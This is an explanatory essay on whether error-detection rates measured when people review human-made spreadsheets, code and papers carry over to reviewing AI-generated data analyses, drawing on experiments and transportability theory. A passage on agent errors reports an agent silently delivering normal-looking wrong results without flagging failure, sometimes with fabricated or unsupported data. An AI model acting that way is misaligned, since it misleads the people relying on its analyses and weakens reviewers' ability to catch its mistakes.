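# Why detection rates measured on human work may not transfer to reviewing AI-generated data analyses

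## Detection rates and what reviews of human work have found

Researchers have measured for decades how well people find mistakes in other people's work. In the usual experiment, a reviewer checks a spreadsheet, computer program or research paper containing errors whose locations are known to the experimenter. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. It is well below 100% for all three kinds of work. Organisations that now ask staff to check the output of AI systems often assume that similar rates apply there.

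A manager who has read that reviewers find about 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet might assume that an employee who checks AI-generated sales analyses catches about the same share. At that rate, an analysis with ten errors goes out with four. If the real rate is 30%, it goes out with seven. The 60% figure comes from spreadsheets that people built, and researchers chose most of the errors in them. It may also hold for AI-generated analyses, but showing that would take evidence.

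The detection rate is the number of errors a reviewer finds divided by the number of errors present, so a reviewer with a 60% detection rate misses 40% of the errors. The rate does not account for false alarms, in which the reviewer flags something that is correct. A reviewer who flags every cell in a spreadsheet has a detection rate of 100%, even though the flags do not help anyone find the errors.

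An AI-generated analysis is a data analysis whose code, numbers and write-up came mainly from a language model or from an agent, a program that lets a language model run code and act on the results over many steps. A human-review baseline is a detection rate measured on work made by people. The baseline transfers if it predicts the detection rate on AI-generated analyses to within a stated margin, such as ten percentage points.

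Experimenters often plant errors themselves, called seeded errors, so that they know how many there are. A natural error is one that the author, human or AI, made unintentionally. Either kind can be a silent error, which leaves a normal-looking result and causes no crash, warning or failed check. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) describes several silent natural errors from published social science. Some authors joined two tables with a many-to-many merge instead of the many-to-one merge they needed, which duplicates rows without stopping the program. In a study of terrorism in Europe, the source data covered only members of the European Union. The authors entered zero attacks for some countries instead of recording the data as missing, but the code still ran and the regression produced coefficients.

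### Spreadsheets and program code

The manager's 60% is the average detection rate that Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports for nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. The individual experiments were simple. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 MBA students search a spreadsheet for eight errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave sixty undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to keep them from hurrying. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the same spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

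That group result is lower than independent reviewing would produce. If each student had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, at least one of three would find it about 95% of the time (one minus 0.37 cubed). The groups' rate was 12 percentage points lower. They found no new errors when they met and only pooled what the members had already found alone. So either the groups dropped some correct finds or, more likely, the members tended to miss the same errors. A second reviewer therefore adds less than the manager might calculate from the 60%, even on human work.

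Detection rates also vary a good deal around the average. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people, with a mean of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience, found an average of 37% of 15 seeded errors. Harder seeded errors are a likelier explanation for the low rate than inexperience, because these participants were experienced and Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which more experienced reviewers finished faster but found no more errors.

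Researchers also reuse test materials. Anderson's spreadsheet was a variation on one that Galletta's group had used. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) compared 13 professionals with 34 students on a spreadsheet adapted from an earlier experiment with 228 students. Reuse makes results comparable, as intended, but it also means that a thousand participants, though a large sample of reviewers, probably reviewed a rather small sample of spreadsheets. The sample of spreadsheets matters more than the sample of reviewers for judging whether a detection rate carries over to a new kind of work.

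Software engineers have studied the same problem for longer through code inspection, in which people read a program line by line to look for faults. Panko (2008) says in *Thinking is Bad* that people inspecting alone find 40% to 60% of all errors and groups find 70% to 80%. Aurigemma and Panko give the same range for individuals and 60% to 80% for one round of team inspection under the rules Fagan published in 1976. Those rules require the team to understand the code and its purpose thoroughly before they start, and limit how much they read in a sitting. Software companies usually run several rounds.

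These figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. In 2016 Panko put the detection rate for lone code inspectors at only 20% to 40%, citing seven papers published between 1978 and 1997. The older range, 40% to 60%, overlaps with this one only at 40%. Even for human-written code, someone who wanted a baseline for a single reviewer could cite Panko for either 20% or 60%.

### Peer review

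Rates for research papers are lower. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. Over the course of the study, they sent all three to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

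The experiment tested training for reviewers. Between papers, one group had face-to-face teaching, another worked through a self-taught package and a third had no training. The training made little difference, but a later Cochrane review of ten studies on training peer reviewers found that training may slightly improve error detection.

Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper in the *BMJ* experiment and found about one of the five minor errors on average. For major errors, the mean was under three and the standard deviation was close to two. Reviewers differed so much that the average of 30% is a poor guide to what any one of them would catch. Houghton also objects to reading these numbers as detection rates, because some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every error. A reviewer who has seen that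 a trial's randomisation was biased has good reason to stop there, so errors left unreported for that reason shouldn't fully count as misses.

Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject a paper, but this probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. If it were the main cause, reviewers who rejected a paper should have listed fewer errors than those who did not. Schroter and colleagues found instead that the reviewers who did not reject a paper, and so had no reason to stop early, found fewer errors overall. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not.

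*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of naturally occurring flaws, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Deficient reporting differs from a flawed method, so the two results don't measure quite the same skill, but neither is reassuring.

Peer reviewers detect errors at about half the rate of students checking a spreadsheet. This may be partly because a spreadsheet inspector can open every formula, while a peer reviewer often has only a written account of the work. An AI-generated analysis has code, like a program, calculated numbers, like a spreadsheet, and a written argument, like a paper. The baseline detection rates for those three range from about 20% to about 60% for one person working alone, and the baselines alone don't give a manager a way to choose which one to use.

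### Errors found and errors present

The closest thing to a modern baseline for checking data analysis comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves.

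The human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major errors, meaning errors that could in principle affect the article's claims. The AI-assisted teams found 0.74 and the AI-led teams 0.23. For minor errors, the averages were 1.00, 1.40 and 0.69, with no statistically significant differences. The ChatGPT models dated from 2024, so the ranking of the three arrangements may well be out of date. Human researchers produced the articles, and AI was used only to review them.

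The figure of 1.70 is a count of errors found, not a detection rate or a measure of how good the reviewing was. A team that finds two errors has found all of them if the article contains two, but only a tenth of them if it contains twenty. The comparison between the three kinds of team is sound, because the researchers assigned them at random and the mix of articles was similar, but the count alone doesn't show how many errors a human-only team misses.

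Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, and Brodeur and colleagues had a partial count. They had chosen articles in which earlier checks had turned up errors that were not yet public, so they could measure the share of these known errors that each team found. On average, the 103 teams missed about 85% of the known errors, a detection rate of around 15%. The human-only teams found more, roughly 22%, though this figure is a rough reconstruction from the researchers' estimates of the differences between groups. Teams also raised an average of 0.68 false alarms each, or about one for every three genuine errors they found.

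Even 15% may overstate the share of errors the teams detected. The list of known errors contains only those that earlier human reviewers had found, which are presumably the easier ones. If the articles also contain errors that nobody has found yet, the teams probably detected a smaller share of the total.

Error counts depend on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a reported problem is an error and whether it is a major one. In the January 2025 version of the study, Brodeur and colleagues reported a human-only average of 1.36 major errors and 1.42 minor ones. In the 2026 version, the averages were 1.70 and 1.00, although the teams and events were the same.

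A missing denominator can mislead in the other direction too. Aurigemma and Panko discuss a 2008 study by Powell, Baker and Lawson, who ran error-checking software over 50 working business spreadsheets and then had people read the remaining formulas. Human reading accounted for only 17.8% of the errors found, which makes the software look far better than the people, but nobody estimated how many errors both had missed. The inspectors spent a little over three hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to the people who built it. If the missed errors were mostly errors of reasoning, which software rarely flags, the comparison could be badly off.

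### Natural errors in place of seeded ones

Seeding a known number of errors makes it possible to calculate a detection rate, but that rate may differ from the rate for natural errors. In 1972 Mills proposed using seeded errors to estimate how many natural errors a program contains. Suppose 20 errors are seeded in a program, and testers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, those 30 are also about 60% of the total, so the program began with about 50 natural errors and about 20 remain.

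The method depends on that "if". People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and Aurigemma and Panko cite work in which the method estimated the remaining easy errors well and the remaining hard ones badly. The manager likewise applies a rate measured on one population of errors to another that may be harder or easier to spot.

So the spreadsheet baseline might have described only the kinds of errors that researchers choose to plant. Aurigemma and Panko tested this with spreadsheets that business undergraduates had built for an earlier study. The students had to turn a written description of a company that made microwave slow cookers into a two-year projected income statement. The task had one correct solution, and a spreadsheet with any error would almost never reach the right bottom line, so the researchers could identify errors they hadn't planted. They counted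 each error once, in the cell where it arose, and ignored cells that were wrong only as a consequence. Forty-four spreadsheets contained a total of 97 errors.

Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each. The researchers told them that it might contain no errors, one error or several. For each error they thought they had found, the inspectors recorded the cell, described the problem and explained how they would fix it. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%.

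That rate is close to the 60% average for seeded errors, and it is the clearest case of one of these baselines holding when the work under review changed. If each of the 97 errors is treated as an independent trial, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to about 66%. The real uncertainty is wider because errors in the same spreadsheet shared one inspector. The paper also gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another. Still, a large gap between the detection rates for seeded and natural errors would have shown up.

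In the second half of the experiment, which is more instructive about transfer, the researchers tested two software tools that scan a spreadsheet and flag suspicious cells. Such tools had looked useful in a 2001 test by Nixon and O'Hara, where four tools scored between 27% and 84% on 17 planted errors. But on the natural errors in the student spreadsheets, five users had 970 opportunities in total to record a helpful flag, and they recorded five, about 0.5%.

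Differences between the tests explain part of that collapse. The tools were different, and Aurigemma and Panko tested only their flagging functions, leaving out the maps that some of them draw of a spreadsheet's structure. But these differences alone probably don't account for a fall from tens of percent to almost nothing. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that natural errors mostly came from planning a formula wrongly, which left nothing odd in the cell for software to detect. Human inspectors also had more trouble with those errors, though far less than the software did, and their overall detection rate stayed roughly the same when the errors were natural rather than seeded. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular detector and particular errors. Changing the errors can affect the rate a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the detector relies on.

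This is mildly good news for the manager, because human reviewers' performance did not depend on the errors being artificial. But the experiment held nearly everything else fixed. Business undergraduates had built the spreadsheets and similar students inspected them, on a task that suited the accounting courses they had all taken. The inspectors had probably made similar mistakes themselves, so they had a fair idea of how the author might have gone wrong.

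### The conditions behind the numbers

All these baselines come from reviews of human work, but they also have other features in common, some of which may matter as much.

The sessions were short. Most of the spreadsheet experiments had people inspect one modest spreadsheet. Brodeur and colleagues allowed seven hours, but that time also had to cover two other tasks. By contrast, Aurigemma and Panko estimate that a commercial inspection of a working spreadsheet takes about 50 hours per person, with a team of three to five. Peer reviewers are a partial exception, since they generally read on their own schedule.

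The errors were also dense. The student inspectors in 1999 had eight to find in one spreadsheet, the *BMJ* reviewers had fourteen in each paper, and the natural-error spreadsheets averaged a little over two each. This density is practical for researchers, because an experiment in which most items contain no errors needs a great many items to measure detection rates. But it also means that a reviewer who kept looking would usually find an error.

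The reviewers were also looking for errors because someone had asked them to. Brodeur and colleagues told every team that it needed to find coding errors, and the articles had been chosen because they contained some. Peer reviewers read to criticise. Aurigemma and Panko came closest to ordinary working conditions by telling inspectors that a spreadsheet might be correct, but the inspectors' only task was still to search for errors. The manager's employee may have been looking at sound analyses for weeks, probably wants to use the numbers as well as check them, and has not been told by an experimenter that there is anything to find.

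## What it takes for a detection rate to transfer

Writing the detection rate as a sum makes it easier to see where each difference between those experiments and the manager's situation comes in.

### The rate as a weighted average

Suppose someone sorts all the errors in a body of work into types, such as wrong joins, mistyped numbers and unsuitable statistical tests. The overall detection rate is then a weighted average:

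D = Σₖ pₖ × dₖ

The overall detection rate, D, is the sum of pₖ × dₖ over every type of error k. Here pₖ is the share of all errors that are of type k, and dₖ is the chance that a reviewer catches an error of that type.

This is arithmetic, and it holds for any way of sorting the errors that gives each error exactly one type. But dₖ depends on more than the error type. It also depends on the base rate (the share of reviewed items that contain an error), the time available for each item, how the work is presented and what the reviewer expects to go wrong.

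AI-generated work has its own values. Call the share of type k in AI work qₖ, and the chance of catching it there eₖ. The gap between the two detection rates is then

D(AI) − D(human) = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) × dₖ + Σₖ qₖ × (eₖ − dₖ)

The first sum is the effect of a different error mix, assuming reviewers catch each type as often as they do in human work. The second is the effect of catching the same types more or less often. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, split differences between study populations in the same way and call the two parts covariate shift and conditional shift.

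In medicine, a detection rate has failed to transfer between two groups of patients. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, had the same experienced pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique, using the same criteria. A genetic test established which patients were infected. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese samples (96%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican ones (66%). Using the Portuguese rate for Mozambique would have overestimated detection by 30 percentage points.

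Lunet and colleagues think the likely reason is that more of the Mozambican infections were mild, with few bacteria to see. Among the infections that the pathologists did find, 5% were mild in Portugal and 21% in Mozambique. This difference in the mix probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if every missed infection was mild, the pathologists found a larger share of the mild infections in the Portuguese samples (5 of 9) than in the Mozambican ones (13 of 45). With numbers this small, that difference could be chance. The "mild" infections in Mozambique could also have been fainter, or something could have changed between the two periods in which the pathologists read the samples.

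Error types can hide the same kind of variation. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes how researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured difficulty by how long a version ran, on average, before it failed, and found that errors of the same type differed in how hard they were to find. Similarly, a join that doubles the number of rows and a join that adds six rows to a million are both wrong joins, but the second is harder to notice. So dₖ is an average over easier and harder errors, and it can change with the mix of errors even when the label stays the same.

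Doctors call this kind of variation between populations the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test goes wrong most often on borderline cases, so its detection rate depends on how many cases are borderline. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test detects 97% of infections in a study that compares hospital patients with people who have no infection, but 72% in the general population. The paper also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, only about one in three of which showed a statistically significant link between a test's accuracy and how common the disease was. A detection rate may therefore stay the same in a new population, but the change of population is still a reason to check it.

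### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument against using human-review baselines for AI-generated analyses has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The chance of catching an error depends on its type, the base rate, the time per item, the presentation and the reviewer's expectations.
2. These factors differ between human work and AI-generated work.
3. The differences do not cancel out.
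4. So a detection rate measured on human work does not predict the rate on AI-generated work.

The claim that detection depends on these factors is about reviewers, so experiments on human work can test it by changing one factor while holding the others constant.

Showing that the factors differ requires measuring both kinds of work. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) provide some measurements for program code. They took human-written functions from open-source projects and had three AI coding assistants rewrite each one from its short description, which gave 787,562 pairs. The AI-written functions were about half as long and had more simple, repeated defects such as unused parameters, while the human code had more of the problems that build up in old projects. Improta and colleagues point out that reviewers developed their habits on human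 code and may be looking for the wrong things in AI-written code.

This is good evidence that the error mix differs, but only for faults that automated tools can flag. Those tools would miss silent errors such as wrong joins, which matter a great deal in data analysis. The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code is worse. The AI-written Python and Java had more security problems, and more severe ones, than the human code, but in C the human code had more of the severe memory-safety problems. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports fewer bugs in model-written solutions to programming questions than in human ones.

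The premise that the differences don't cancel out is the hardest to support. Suppose a harder mix of errors lowers the detection rate by 15 percentage points, but giving reviewers more time per analysis raises it by 12, for a net drop of 3 points. A manager who needs the baseline to be right to within 10 points can still use it, although two factors have changed. So the premise has to be that the net difference is larger than the manager's margin.

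To test whether a detection rate transfers, similar reviewers can check both human and AI-generated work with known errors, under the conditions that the manager cares about. This is simpler than estimating the effect of every factor and adding them up, which would require knowing all the factors and how they interact. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran part of such a test. They asked people to find flaws in summaries, some written by a model and some by humans, to test whether AI-written critiques helped. But they counted the flaws that people found, and did not know the total number of natural flaws. The only summaries with a flaw known in advance were ones that people had written to be misleading.

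Without a direct comparison, we can conclude only that nobody has shown the baseline to transfer. That is a good enough reason for the manager not to plan around 60%, but it doesn't justify using 30% instead.

### Two identical analyses

Authorship by itself does not affect whether a reviewer catches an error, so the objection that an error is an error, whoever made it, is partly right. Suppose a person and an AI system write identical analyses of the same sales data, and a reviewer gets one without being told who wrote it. The chance of catching each error must be the same for both analyses, because the reviewer sees the same thing either way.

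Any real difference in detection must therefore come from something that usually goes along with authorship. AI systems may make different errors from people, or write them up more smoothly, even if a particular pair of analyses matches. The conditions of review may also differ, for instance if the employee now gets forty analyses a week instead of four, or can no longer ask a colleague why some rows are missing. Finally, what the reviewer knows or guesses about the author could matter, since someone who believes that an AI wrote the analysis may check different things.

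The objection is right about a single error on a page, but a detection rate is an average over many errors, analyses and review conditions.

Reviewers can't guess which of the identical pair is AI-generated, because both texts contain the same clues. Their guesses can matter once human and AI work look different. Many readers are poor at telling the two apart. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. An employee who reviews AI output all week may be closer to that group than to the lecturers, so removing the author's name from an analysis may not hide whether a person or an AI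 wrote it.

### When a result may travel

Statisticians have a formal theory of when a finding from one population applies to another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. They complain that writing on the subject mostly describes "threats", or what could go wrong, and seldom states the assumptions under which a result would transfer. A list of ways AI work differs from human work is a list of such threats.

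In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can multiply each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results. The same calculation for error detection is Σₖ qₖ × dₖ, where qₖ is the share of errors in AI work that are of type k and dₖ is the rate at which reviewers catch that type in human work. It gives the right answer if reviewers catch each type equally often in AI work, so that eₖ equals dₖ.

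In Pearl and Bareinboim's next example, the researchers don't know anyone's age and have only a measure of language skill, which tends to go with age. They need to adjust the result if New Yorkers score differently because New Yorkers are older, but the unadjusted result is correct if New Yorkers are the same age and merely learn the skill earlier. The researchers can't distinguish these cases using the skill scores alone, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

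An error's type is probably this kind of stand-in. Errors are hard to catch when they leave little trace, and type is only a rough guide to how much trace an error leaves. An analyst who counts the error types in AI work and reweights the human catch rates accordingly could therefore end up with a worse estimate than the original 60%.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which an extra arrow marks each place where two populations might differ. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the process there is the same in both. The identical analyses justify leaving out a direct arrow from authorship to detection. The arrows to the errors, the conditions of review and the reviewer's beliefs have to stay until there is evidence for removing them. If every part of the diagram has an arrow, no experimental result carries over, and the only option is to measure again.

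In practice, reweighting is often not enough even between similar populations. Jin and colleagues examined 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from another, adjusting for participant characteristics such as age, gender and education. Ranges that should have contained the new result 95% of the time did so less often. But the unexplained part of the difference was usually smaller than the part they could observe, once they had put both on a common scale. That pattern may not help much here, because they limit it to settings where researchers try to keep everything the same and small differences arise by accident. Replacing a human author with an AI system is a large and deliberate change.

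Reweighting also requires a source study that includes some of each group. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, adopt Egami and Hartman's distinction between participants' characteristics, which vary within a study, and features of the setting, which do not. Their main example uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for features of the setting, such as interest rates and loan sizes. More borrowers in the same six countries would make each country's result more precise without adding a comparison.

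The spreadsheet baselines have an extreme form of this problem because people built every spreadsheet. Testing another thousand participants would make the 60% estimate for human work more precise, but it would not show how the detection rate would differ, if at all, had an AI built the spreadsheets.

### Number, ranking and bound

Saying that a baseline transfers can mean that the detection rate is the same for AI-generated analyses, that errors keep the same order from easiest to hardest to detect, or that the human-work rate is at least an upper or lower bound. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true when the others are false.

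A detection rate transfers only if the mix of error types and the catch rate for each type stay roughly the same, or if their changes cancel out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewing system caught 71 of them. But nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers, so 71% is not yet a prediction of the detection rate there.

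A ranking of error types by how often reviewers catch them is less informative than a detection rate but still useful, because it can transfer even when the rate changes a lot. If reviewers caught every type of error half as often in AI work, the overall rate would fall but the order would stay the same. If the types that reviewers tend to miss in human work are also the ones they miss in AI work, the manager can put extra checks there without knowing the detection rate. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, made by the experimenter deleting information. Human reviewers plausibly also find missing information hard to notice, whoever left it out, but this test doesn't establish that.

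The manager needs to know only the direction of the difference to use the baseline as a bound. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI review system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had planted in papers, so the planted-error rate overstated how often those systems caught real mistakes. Human reviewers may not follow the same pattern. The students in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment found natural errors about as often as other participants had found seeded ones.

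The detection rate for AI-generated analyses could be higher or lower than the 60% measured on human work. AI errors may be subtler, which would lower the rate. But shorter code leaves less to read, a reviewer who has seen a repeated mistake once may spot it quickly the next time, and someone who distrusts AI may check more carefully. Treating 60% as an upper bound requires evidence that these effects are smaller than the ones that make errors harder to catch.

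When the evidence can't determine a detection rate, Boyarsky and colleagues recommend stating how large the unknown effects could be and calculating the range that follows. Suppose a firm finds that its staff catch 60% of errors in human analyses that they review slowly, and 40% in AI analyses that they review quickly. The firm can't tell how much of the 20-point drop comes from the change of author and how much from the shorter review time, so it doesn't know what its staff would catch in AI analyses if they reviewed them slowly. If the two effects add together, and the firm assumes that neither exceeds 15 points in either direction, then the change of author lowers the rate by 5 to 15 points, and staff reviewing AI analyses slowly would catch between 45% and 55% of errors. If the firm allowed effects of up to 30 points, the range would be 30% to 70%, which is too wide to show even whether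 the change of author makes errors harder to catch.

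## Differences in the types of error

A change in the mix of errors affects the overall detection rate only if reviewers catch some types of error more often than others. These differences are large in spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko report separate results for each of the 15 seeded errors in Anderson's 2004 experiment with 65 people.

| Seeded error | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
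| Range is incorrect | 57% | 9% |
| Sum counts additional cells | 57% | 9% |
| Operator precedence error | 57% | 9% |
| Typed 25 instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| COUNTIF (one error) | 51% | 18% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in data | 32% | 0% |
| Sums values when it should not | 17% | 0% |
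| Value stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| COUNTIF (another error) | 8% | 9% |
| VLOOKUP | 6% | 9% |
| Y2K problem | 2% | 36% |
| Mean | 37% | 27% |

(COUNTIF counts the cells that meet a condition, VLOOKUP finds a value in a table, and a Y2K problem comes from storing years as two digits.)

More than half of the participants found each of the seven easiest errors, while fewer than one in ten found each of the three hardest. The 37% average therefore depends heavily on which errors Anderson chose to plant. Excluding the three hardest raises the average to 44% for the same people and spreadsheet.

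The two COUNTIF errors had detection rates of 51% and 8%, so the function involved is a poor guide to how easily people notice an error.

Detection rates also vary by type for natural errors, though the evidence is thinner. Aurigemma and Panko divided the 97 errors in their student spreadsheets into planning errors, where the student had the wrong formula in mind, and execution errors, where the student entered the right formula wrongly. Inspectors found 39 of 81 planning errors (48%) and 11 of 16 execution errors (69%). With only 16 execution errors, that gap could be due to chance. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two categories total 97 even though the researchers could not classify four errors. But the direction of the gap makes sense, because a typing slip is more likely than a planning error to leave something odd in the cell.

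### What a change of mix can do

Two of Anderson's rates are enough to show how a change of mix works. His participants found an incorrect range 57% of the time, and a sum of values that should not be added 17% of the time. Suppose that these are the only two types of error. In human analyses 60% of errors are incorrect ranges and 40% are wrong sums, while in AI-generated analyses the split is 20% and 80%. These mixes are invented. The detection rates would be:

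Human analyses: 0.6 × 57% + 0.4 × 17% = 41%

AI-generated analyses: 0.2 × 57% + 0.8 × 17% = 25%

The rate falls by 16 percentage points even though reviewers catch each type of error as often as before. A manager who needs the baseline to be right to within 10 points could not use it. But the mix of errors has to change a lot to have this effect. The two catch rates are 40 points apart, so the share of wrong sums has to rise by more than 25 points to move the overall rate by more than 10.

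The same calculation with planning and execution errors gives a much smaller effect. In Aurigemma and Panko's experiment, 84% of the errors were planning errors and 16% were execution errors, which gives an overall detection rate of 0.84 × 48% + 0.16 × 69% = 51%. An AI system presumably makes few typing slips. If all its errors were planning errors, the rate would be 48%, only three points lower. The drop is small because most of the human errors in that experiment were already planning errors, which are harder to detect.

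So a harder mix of errors could lower the detection rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether AI systems make many more of the specific errors reviewers almost never notice, such as those at the bottom of Anderson's table. A general increase in planning errors would not lower it much.

### The mix in human work

The mix of human errors differs between studies, so there is no single mix to compare AI errors with. Panko sorts spreadsheet errors into logic errors, mechanical errors (such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell) and omissions. In an experiment he published with Halverson in 2001, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In a 1998 experiment with Sprague, which used a different task, 44% were logic errors, 3% were mechanical and 53% were omissions.

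The wording of the 1998 task explains most of its omissions. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall, which comes to 48 hours of labour. Participants often forgot one of the three numbers. Someone who left out the crew size would have arrived at 24 hours. A couple of sentences in the instructions therefore made omissions the most common type of error. If an AI system had done a different task and 31% of its errors were omissions, it would be easy to attribute that share to the AI when it was really due to the task.

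Panko calls omissions especially dangerous and says that people rarely detect them, particularly when the author has misunderstood the situation. Yet the error that Anderson's participants found most often was an omitted variable, at 58%.

The two claims probably concern different situations. If a formula leaves out a variable that has its own labelled cell, a reviewer can notice that nothing uses the cell. But if crew size appears nowhere in the spreadsheet, the reviewer has to know from another source that it matters. Both are omissions, so a count of omissions in AI work would not by itself show whether reviewers will miss them.

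AI reviewers have trouble with missing information. The first errors Litvak planted in psychology papers were so basic that the AI models caught nearly all of them, so he had to delete text as well as alter it to make the test harder. In the final test of 100 errors, the best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One was the removal of a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A manager who adds several AI reviewers should therefore expect them to catch many of the errors that one alone would miss, but perhaps not missing information.

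### What goes wrong in AI-generated analyses

In 2026, several research groups classified the errors that data analysis agents make. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. It delivered nothing in only 84 tasks. DS-STAR checks its work repeatedly as it runs, so the wrong results had got past its own checks.

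In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the program paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. A reviewer who expects five rows has a good chance of noticing this. In another task, a join dropped a whole year of data and the analysis continued without it. This error seems harder to spot, since every remaining row may be correct.

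Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one main category. About 42% of the errors were in the scope or selection of data, and about 30% were wrong transformations, such as faulty joins. The rest were wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data.

Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, found something similar when they tested an agent on questions about government data. Missing filters caused 32.4% of its wrong answers. For example, a population table may have rows for men, women and the total, and an agent that adds up all the rows counts everyone twice. Another 23.2% came from errors in transforming the data, such as misreading dates that begin with the day or failing to convert "1,234,567" from text to a number. The agent chose the wrong table in only 4.3% of cases.

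Two of these closely resemble errors in Anderson's table. Counting a total along with its parts is a case of summing values that should not be added, which 17% of his participants found. Only 15% found a number stored as text. These low rates are the best reason in these studies to think that AI errors might be harder to catch than average, but the resemblance is only between short descriptions. Anderson's participants were searching cells, while someone reviewing an agent's work may be reading code, where a missing conversion could be easier or harder to notice.

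The most common errors also depend on how people use the agent. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) gave agents a series of requests about the same data, with about 33 requests per series on average. Later requests changed earlier definitions, tried temporary assumptions or went back to a previous version. Between 52% and 69% of the failures, depending on the model, came from losing track of this history. In the largest group, the agent handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result, so a reviewer who reads only the latest answer would find no mistake in it.

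Aurigemma and Panko counted each error only where it arose. Applying that rule to Xu and colleagues' study would eliminate its largest error category and make the mix of errors look quite different, even though the agents' work would be the same.

### Stronger models and harder errors

More capable models make fewer errors, and they also make different kinds of errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) tested 15 models on scientific data analysis and located the first mistake in each wrong answer. The model could misunderstand the question, choose the wrong variables, use the wrong method, misjudge how the variables were related, or draw a conclusion that the analysis did not support. Small models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models usually got the question and the variables right, but still chose unsuitable methods and misjudged how the variables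 were related.

Part of this shift comes from recording only the first mistake. If a model picks the wrong variable, a later mistake in its statistical method isn't counted. Better models pick the right variable more often, so more of their statistical mistakes are recorded. Shi and colleagues similarly attribute the change to better early steps, not to worse reasoning later. Whatever its cause, the shift matters because reviewers see the errors that remain.

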